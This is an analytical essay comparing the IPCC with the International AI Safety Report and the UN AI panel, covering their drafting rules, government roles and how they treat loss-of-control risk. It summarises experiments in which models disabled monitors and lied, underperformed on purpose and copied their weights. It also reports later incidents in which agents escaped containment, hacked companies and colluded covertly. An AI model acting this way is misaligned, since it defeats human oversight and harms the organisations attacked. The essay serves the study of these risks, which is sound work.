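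The December talks also showed that some countries can reach a consensus while others have no chance to object. The talks took place online, and more than 30 African countries had warned beforehand of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. In his memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he declared membership contrary to American interests. According to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the administration said many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies".

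The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. A government leaves by ceasing to attend, pay or nominate authors. The United States had already done so, and in early 2025 it missed a full session for the first time. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal calculates that the United States had provided about $67 million in total, around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union.

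The seventh assessment still has 55 authors at American institutions. Other bodies nominated them when their government didn't, and universities and philanthropies are raising money for their travel. American funding for the IPCC may also return. Trump cut American contributions in 2017, other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying. But the IPCC plans six or seven years ahead, so it can't easily rely on a contributor whose support may change with each election.

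A government's agreement to a finished text remains in place after that government leaves office. American delegates took part in approving the 2021 summary, and the IPCC's rules allow errors in a published report to be corrected but don't provide for a new government to withdraw its predecessor's consent. Trump therefore can't remove the word "unequivocal" from the summary, though he can ignore it. If the United States stays away from the coming approval sessions, it will have no say over the wording of the seventh assessment, and its critics won't be able to cite American approval of that wording.

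## How the International AI Safety Report is written

Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, decides what it covers, who writes it and what the final text says. No government approves the wording. The UK government announced the rules for the report in February 2024 and described them as inspired by bodies such as the IPCC, but they have no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments.

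### From the mandate to a finished text

The rules for carrying out the Bletchley mandate appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Writers must state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. They may cite work that has not been through peer review, because the field moves quickly, but only if it is of high quality. The detailed procedures formally covered only the first two publications. The 2026 edition followed a similar process:

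1. Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, led a writing team of more than 30 people.
2. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
3. A combined draft went to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups.
4. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

The companies that commented on the draft of the first edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report discusses. Government nominees also commented. The writers took both groups' comments into account, but neither group could insist on a change. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page therefore goes too far when it claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

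The British government still does much of the administration. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on choosing writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The Crown owns the 2026 text, though anyone may reuse it under an open licence. A British minister and an Indian one wrote forewords.

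According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it, its individual writers and advisers, or even Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. So nobody is on record as agreeing with every sentence.

### What the nominated panel does

Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

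The 2024 rules require the panel to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to get its members to agree, and the chair decides if they fail. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy. The UK government had earlier written that the panel oversaw the interim report, which suggests more authority than the rules gave it.

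Panel members are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. Some are civil servants, but Japan nominated a Sony executive and Brazil a professor. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, told Silicon Republic in *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that he had acted as a conduit to the country's AI experts. A nominee's comment is therefore not necessarily their government's position.

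The 2024 interim report had a page headed "Differing views". The contents list of the 2026 edition shows no such page, but that doesn't prove everyone agreed. A country's nominee who loses an argument may prefer to drop it than have an objection printed next to the country's name.

### What "backed by over 30 countries" means

The official press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The release for the 2026 edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), more accurately described it as backed by an advisory panel with nominees from those countries and organisations. The total exceeds 30 only because it includes the three organisations.

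A government that "backed" the report supported the project and nominated someone to comment on drafts, but did not endorse the findings. China's nomination of a professor from its Academy of Sciences, for example, doesn't commit the Chinese government to any of the report's claims about models that deceive their testers.

Ministers can easily make the experts' agreement sound broader than it is. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DSIT, the UK science department, presented the first edition as "significant progress made towards an international consensus" on the risks. That edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both statements may be true, but a member of parliament who read only the letter would probably have overestimated how much the experts agreed.

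### The American refusal

The United States took part at first. An official from the Department of Commerce sat on the panel in 2024, and a lawyer from the same department was still on the membership list in July 2025. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the number of countries at 30. The 2026 edition lists 29, omitting only the United States.

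When the 2026 edition came out on 3 February, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The published rules don't mention signatures, so the United States probably did not want its name on the list of supporters. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better", but the report did not depend on American support.

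The American government has not publicly explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment at the time. The government may have objected to the content, or it may just have been withdrawing from international commitments. The second explanation fits the timing, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January and President Trump had just ordered its withdrawal from 66 other bodies. However, it was not refusing all international work on AI, since it stayed in the network of testing institutes. Under either explanation, the refusal is very little evidence about whether the findings are right, because the administration has not publicly identified any finding it considers wrong.

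### Five publications in under two years

| Publication | Date | Contributors or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts; the OECD joins the panel |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Risk management and technical safeguards |
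| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 experts; the United States drops out |

The writers added the Key Updates because they found the original schedule too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

The series has no permanent host. In January 2025 the UK government said it would keep running the secretariat until countries agreed on one. Some people had proposed the network of institutes as host, but Araujo and colleagues noted that it would be hard to make the report legitimate there and to avoid duplicating UN and OECD work. Since then, Bengio has also become co-chair of the UN panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

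The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which earlier editions covered, to concentrate on *emerging risks*, those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and because the UN panel would cover the broader effects. That division of labour is sensible, but the UN panel's first report came nearly five months after the 2026 edition.

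Because of the narrowing, the 2026 edition also lacks the interim report's section on market concentration, a subject Bengio cares about. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published at the launch, he complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could help create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

The other big change was the use of forecasts and scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped produce forecasts of AI capabilities. The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. A dated forecast is useful partly because it is much easier to refute than a statement that progress might slow down, continue or speed up.

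These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of tasks they could handle had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued from the end of 2025, agents could complete tasks that take a person about 58 hours by the end of 2029. If the length doubled every five months, which is close to UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, the figure would be about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks.

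### How the 2026 edition treats loss of control

The International AI Safety Report limits the scope of its section on loss of control, a risk that experts dispute. The section covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer run their own institutions.

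The International AI Safety Report breaks the risk of losing control of AI into three conditions. An AI system would need the *capabilities* to undermine human control, a *propensity* to use them that way, and a *deployment environment* that gave it the opportunity. For example, a model that could copy itself to another computer would still need a tendency to do so and access to that computer. This division helps organise the evidence, because testing for one condition reveals little about the other two.

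Most of the evidence on capabilities comes from experiments:

- **Evading oversight.** Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it.
- **Recognising tests.** In its written reasoning during a test, OpenAI's o3 model asked whether it should fail on purpose in order to be deployed.
- **Hiding abilities.** Some models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
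- **Persisting.** One model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps they would need to spread, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

The evidence on propensity is thinner. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended and could pursue it competently. This is a problem for developers, but a game character missing a coin is very different from a system resisting its operators.

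The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". It did not estimate how likely loss of control was in the future. According to the report, some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention given their potential severity. The report doesn't attach numbers to these phrases, as the IPCC does to "very likely", so a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means 5% of the field or half of it, or whether "sufficiently likely" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

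The International AI Safety Report attributes experts' disagreement about catastrophic risk to their different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. It cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that catastrophe is implausible, but it doesn't say which side has the better arguments.

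I think this is fair, but it makes the dispute sound calmer than it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the report, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed such fears outright. The section doesn't attribute either view to anyone by name, so policymakers can see what experts disagree about but can't tell how sharply they disagree.

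### Is the evidence dilemma neutral?

The evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues state it, doesn't determine whether to act early or wait for proof. An invented example shows what would settle the choice. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and, if real, would cost an unprepared country £100 billion. The country can adopt a rule now for £10 billion, but because the evidence is poor, the rule would prevent the damage only 80% of the time. If the country waits a year, it will know whether the danger is real and can then adopt a rule for the same price that works 90% of the time. But there is a chance, *q*, that a real danger does its damage before the year is up.

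expected cost of acting now = 10 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = £14 billion

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × [100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)] = 4 + 16*q* (in £ billion)

The 20 in the second line is the cost of the better rule plus the expected damage from its remaining 10% chance of failure. Waiting is cheaper unless *q* is above about 63%. If each rule cost only £2 billion, that threshold would fall to about 20%. Whether waiting is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the cost of acting and on how likely the damage is to come before the evidence. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate either for loss of control.

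The International AI Safety Report leans slightly towards action in how it applies the dilemma. It focuses on the risks with the thinnest evidence and does not attempt a full assessment of AI's benefits, so readers learn more about the possible harms of delay than about those of early restrictions. It also says that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare" for it despite the uncertainty, but acknowledges that keeping AI out of critical systems could mean losing some of its benefits.

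The UN panel's version of the dilemma leans further towards acting early. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it. This leaves out the danger of acting too early, and without that danger there isn't much of a dilemma.

Favouring action can still be justified. A bad law is usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe, and precautions that impose little burden can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. But these are arguments about trade-offs and values, and readers should be able to see that they are not scientific findings.

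### What events have overtaken

The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. By the end of 2026, several of its statements were out of date.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) summarises the panel's warning that agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous sub-goals, organise into hierarchies and try to cover their tracks.

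| Position in the 2026 edition | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers had seen early forms of the relevant capabilities in specific laboratory settings | Agents got out of internal environments and hacked real companies |
| There was little evidence of AI agents colluding with each other | OpenAI's agents cooperated covertly before the July attack |
| Agents reliably failed on longer tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network without help, in a median of 15.4 hours |

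The main conclusion about loss of control has held up better than the evidence behind it. When agents acted against outsiders during a UK AISI test in July, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so they had a clear path to regaining control. But a policymaker who read in February that the worrying behaviour was mostly confined to laboratories would have had a poor idea of what to expect that summer.

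### Criticisms and replies

The International AI Safety Report has accepted the criticism that it is too slow, and the Key Updates are a response to it. Short papers do help with speed. The UN panel's brief covered the attack on Hugging Face about two months after it happened, while a yearly report could have taken much longer. But short papers also give outside reviewers less time to find mistakes.

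Others have criticised the focus on risk. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, recommended that a UN panel cover benefits as well, so that as many countries as possible would take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that many researchers wanted Bengio's report to keep focusing on the risks of advanced AI. Having two bodies with different remits partly satisfies both groups. Governments that care mainly about economic growth have less reason to read Bengio's report, but a broader report would have less room for details such as how a model hides its abilities.

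A third criticism comes from research on the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI research conference should organise expert consensus, repeats a complaint that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes, because experts can agree on those most easily. Unlikely disasters may then get too little attention. The criticism applies less to Bengio's report, because the chair can settle the text without full agreement and the writers gave a whole section to a risk with no agreed numerical estimate. But the chair's power to settle the text makes it depend more on one person's judgement, and Bengio has strong public views on AI risk. The rules offer some protection by letting panel members ask for their dissent to be printed.

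Descriptions of safeguards are also easily read as recommendations. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, but a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, said the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. Bengio and colleagues had written that layering several safeguards makes systems more robust. That is a technical finding, but a minister who wants robust systems will naturally read it as advice.

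## How the United Nations panel reaches its findings

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI wrote their first report in about four months, with few rules. As with the *International AI Safety Report*, no government approves the text. Governments do vote on the panel's members, and the United States voted against them.

### A resolution that left the rules open

The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Before reaching that consensus, countries argued at length about the panel's independence. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say for governments in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed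 any channel for government influence.

Both sides had reasonable arguments, since a country with few AI researchers may have no other way to get its problems onto the agenda, but a government could use the same channel to get an awkward finding removed. Keeping technology companies at a distance was easier to agree on, although four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

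Under the resolution, panel members serve in a personal capacity for three years, disclose conflicts of interest, and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. The resolution doesn't specify how members should draft, review or agree on a text. Member governments decide such rules for the IPCC, but the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed that an advisory council review the annual report, to "balance scientific independence with political legitimacy", but the panel has no such council.

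Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own offices out of the panel's decisions. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator and its staff as handling fundraising and communications. The people who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on content.

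Negotiators tightened one limit on the panel's scope during drafting. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The July draft said that the panel's activities were "limited to" non-military AI, and the final text kept that wording. The panel can therefore assess whether AI helps terrorists make biological weapons, but not whether it helps armies make them.

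### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the final 40.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not take part. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted that one was held. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*,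 the United States thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

The panel's members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so American opposition did not keep Americans off the panel. The 117 governments endorsed the members before the panel had written anything, so their vote is not evidence for or against any of its findings.

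### Annual reports and thematic briefs

The panel produces an annual report and, when it sees a need, shorter *thematic briefs*. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for all 193 member states, which first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next report is due for the second meeting, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after the New York meeting, although the panel's members serve until February 2029.

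Oweke writes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The difference was probably small in the first year, because the annual report was also rushed. The members first met on 3 March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published on 1 July. Their account of the process mentions no outside review, and they say the preliminary report prepares for wider consultation with external experts. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues put the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* through two rounds of review.

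Gill said in a United Nations press release that the realities the panel described were now "independently verified". The panel's members are independent of the UN, but they reviewed existing studies rather than repeating them.

### What the preliminary report covers

The preliminary report has seven areas, with 386 references in 58 pages. These are examples of what the panel reports in each:

| Area | Example |
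|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, but underperformed in a later assessment |
| Economy | Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%; Danish data show almost no effect |
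| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
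| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

The panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. It also stresses the question of who controls the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel also finds that access to AI is not enough to secure its benefits. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a care network was already in place to treat patients.

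The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But the text includes the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and it describes a UN-based forum for talks with AI developers as "one promising option". A government that disagreed with these statements could fairly call them recommendations. Guterres was blunter at the launch, where he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

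### How the panel states confidence

The panel has no fixed scale for expressing confidence in its findings. A disclaimer says the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". A reader can't tell how many members accepted a given sentence.

The panel states its uncertainty most clearly in a list of seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, its harm to the environment, and how much it helps people outside governments misuse biology and chemistry. Loss of control isn't on the list, but the list gives only examples, so the omission doesn't mean the panel is confident about it. Elsewhere the members write that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems get more freedom to act, but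 they give no number or reference to support this.

The panel has no common scale for expressing confidence, so the same claim can appear at two strengths. In one chapter the panel refers to documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Fifteen pages later, in a longer discussion, it acknowledges that experts dispute whether recent cases involved AI interference. If the panel had needed to label each passage "medium confidence" or "high confidence", somebody would probably have noticed the mismatch.

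In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask for this kind of language and want the panel to publish how it weighs evidence and what counts as a consensus. The critics don't object to having a panel, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one. They point out that the panel's job is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement, and they think the report plays down the disagreement.

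Some chapters explain why experts disagree. The economics chapter gives forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, and explains which assumptions separate them. The passages on loss of control give no similar account of researchers who find it implausible. The report was written in four months and still covered the economists' dispute, so it could have covered the dispute about control too.

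Tucker and colleagues also wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel has since stated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief deals with the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. OECD's record of the incident, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. OpenAI published its own 38-page account on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The brief therefore came out two months after the first reports and less than four weeks after the fullest source.

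The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) describes how the brief separates what happened in the incident from what could happen in the future. The incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel also examines how the same mechanisms could lead to worse outcomes with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

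The claim about causes, which connects the observation to the forecast, is the hardest part to establish. The panel says that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. One breach can't show that training methods in general are at fault, so the panel also draws on wider research into misaligned agents, and the strength of its claim depends on that research.

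The press release also leads with the warning that stopping this incident "is no assurance" that people will keep control of more capable systems. This is correct, but no single success could provide such an assurance.

The September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In February, Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes from a test network and is back under control the next day might meet the September definition but not the February one. Because Bengio helped lead both projects, readers could easily assume that the term had kept its meaning and overestimate how much the danger had grown.

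### Who is missing from the definition of AI?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to another definition. The preliminary report describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio argues that this removes the people who design and train them, and that governments which use the report will copy the omission into policy. He traces the change through four texts:

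| Text | Where objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | They are "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | They are "explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | They are "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |

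Salvaggio partly blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks draws attention to the machine and so helps the industry advertise its products. The table doesn't support that explanation very well, because the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, more than two years before the panel had any members.

The best reply to Salvaggio is that a definition of AI only has to establish what counts as AI, while other parts of a law or report can assign responsibility. The EU's definition doesn't name developers, yet the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The panel also discusses developers at length. It says that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio quotes the last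 point with approval.

A definition that refers to "human-defined objectives" also has a technical problem. It assumes that people set every goal, but the agent that learned to run to the coin's old location was pursuing a goal that nobody had given it.

Even so, Salvaggio is right that the panel tends to write as though AI systems act on their own. It states that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, but companies trained those chatbots on human preferences and decided to release them. Putting "designed" back into the definition, as the EU did, would not make it less accurate, but putting "human-defined" back would.

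### Two assessments with the same leader

Besides Bengio, at least two other members of the UN panel worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to its 2026 edition. The panel cites that edition seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The edition appears twice in the panel's reference list, as numbers 10 and 21.

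The same warning sometimes appears in both reports only because the second group of scientists cited the first, and a minister may mistake this for independent confirmation. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw views on AI risk converging across international meetings and thought the two reports were part of the reason. If so, some of that agreement may come from the same few people and studies.

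An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and that each assessment would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After the first report, the reader should be 50% confident. The effect of the second depends on how its authors reached the same conclusion:

| How the second group reached its conclusion | Confidence after both reports |
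|---|---|
| Independently | 80% |
| With an even chance of either copying the first group or judging independently | 60% |
| By copying the first group | 50% |

The overlap varies by subject and can't be expressed as one number. Most of the panel's 386 references are to other work, and Ressa and many other members come from fields far from Bengio's. Readers can use the references to check a particular claim. If both reports rest on the same study, the second adds little unless its authors re-examined the study's methods.

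Overlap also makes it easier to see what the summer's events changed, because the September brief uses nearly the same three conditions for loss of control as Bengio's report did in February. Dividing up the subjects saves effort, but it means that only the UN panel now covers bias and privacy in any depth. Both assessments cover the dangers of the most advanced models, but under the same leader, so governments don't get two fully independent opinions on either set of risks.

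## How AI risk assessment differs from climate assessment

Most people who proposed an "IPCC for AI" in 2023 wanted to copy the IPCC's reviews of research but not its practice of having governments approve the summaries. The AI assessments that followed also lack government approval. Whether that was a mistake depends on how closely AI resembles climate as a subject and how much experts agree.

### The proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

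The proposal closest to the IPCC came from Joseph Bak-Coleman, Zeynep Tufekci and other researchers, who argued in *Nature* in May 2023 for an intergovernmental panel on digital technology that would represent the interests of UN member states. They hoped the panel would show where companies disclose too little and push regulators to require more disclosure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023).

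Technology executives wanted governments less involved. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a *Financial Times* article, Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed a panel of "computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats". It would track which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. They admired the IPCC for staying out of primary research and policy proposals, but didn't mention that diplomats approve its summaries.

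Eight days later they published a list of design principles with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel that would have no regulatory power and would protect companies' intellectual property, so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said that oversight could start with a body like the IPCC (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). An article in Noema proposed a Global AI Observatory that would work closely with governments but move much faster than the IPCC.

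Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single body could be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once, so they recommended two. The UN would write broad reports with governments over several years, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists hosted elsewhere would report every year on advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN panel led only by scientists might dilute the material on AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

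The UN then set up a scientist-led panel anyway.

### Six differences between the fields

A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs the same radiation today as it did in 1990, so an accurate measurement from then is still accurate. An AI developer, however, can change its model in response to a finding. If UK AISI finds a way past a model's safeguards and the company closes it, the finding was correct but no longer describes the model. A finding about an AI model therefore needs to include the model's name and the date of the test. When a developer fixes a problem after a warning, critics can also mistake the warning for a false alarm.

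Climate and AI assessments also differ in who holds the data. The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* points out that the IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research. Much of the best information about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first *International AI Safety Report* had no way to take in proprietary or classified data, and suggested that trusted intermediaries, possibly the AI safety institutes, could pass it on. Without such a channel, a lack of published evidence for a danger is only weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

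Climate science is much older than the study of AI risk. In 1859 John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause. Researchers have since had time to see predictions come true or fail. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about controlling intelligent machines in the middle of the twentieth century, but nearly all the experiments on general-purpose models are from the past few years. AI assessors therefore have to rely more on expert judgement, and they have less of a track record for judging the experts.

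AI assessments also go out of date faster. The planet warms by roughly 0.2°C in a decade, so a six-year-old IPCC report is still a decent guide to the climate. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of programming tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would double twelve times in a seven-year IPCC cycle, so an agent that could do half an hour's work at the start would be doing about a year's work by the end.

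Expert opinion moves quickly too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The date by which the combined answers gave this a 50% chance was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later panel. Soon after one of the panel's surveys closed, AI matched a benchmark result that the median expert had forecast for 2030.

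Governments agree to the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but for AI they agree only to the people who comment on drafts or sit on the UN panel. AI scientists can therefore publish a sentence that a government dislikes, but nobody can later hold that government to it.

AI companies take part directly in assessing AI risk, whereas the fossil fuel industry is mostly outside the IPCC and is represented in its approval sessions mainly through oil-producing states. AI companies run many of the relevant experiments, comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* and employ some members of the UN panel, and their executives helped promote the idea of such a panel. Excluding them would leave the assessors ignorant of the newest systems. The direction of any bias is also harder to predict, because an AI company may gain from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful, while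 an oil company gains if people think its product is harmless.

### Measuring agreement about the climate

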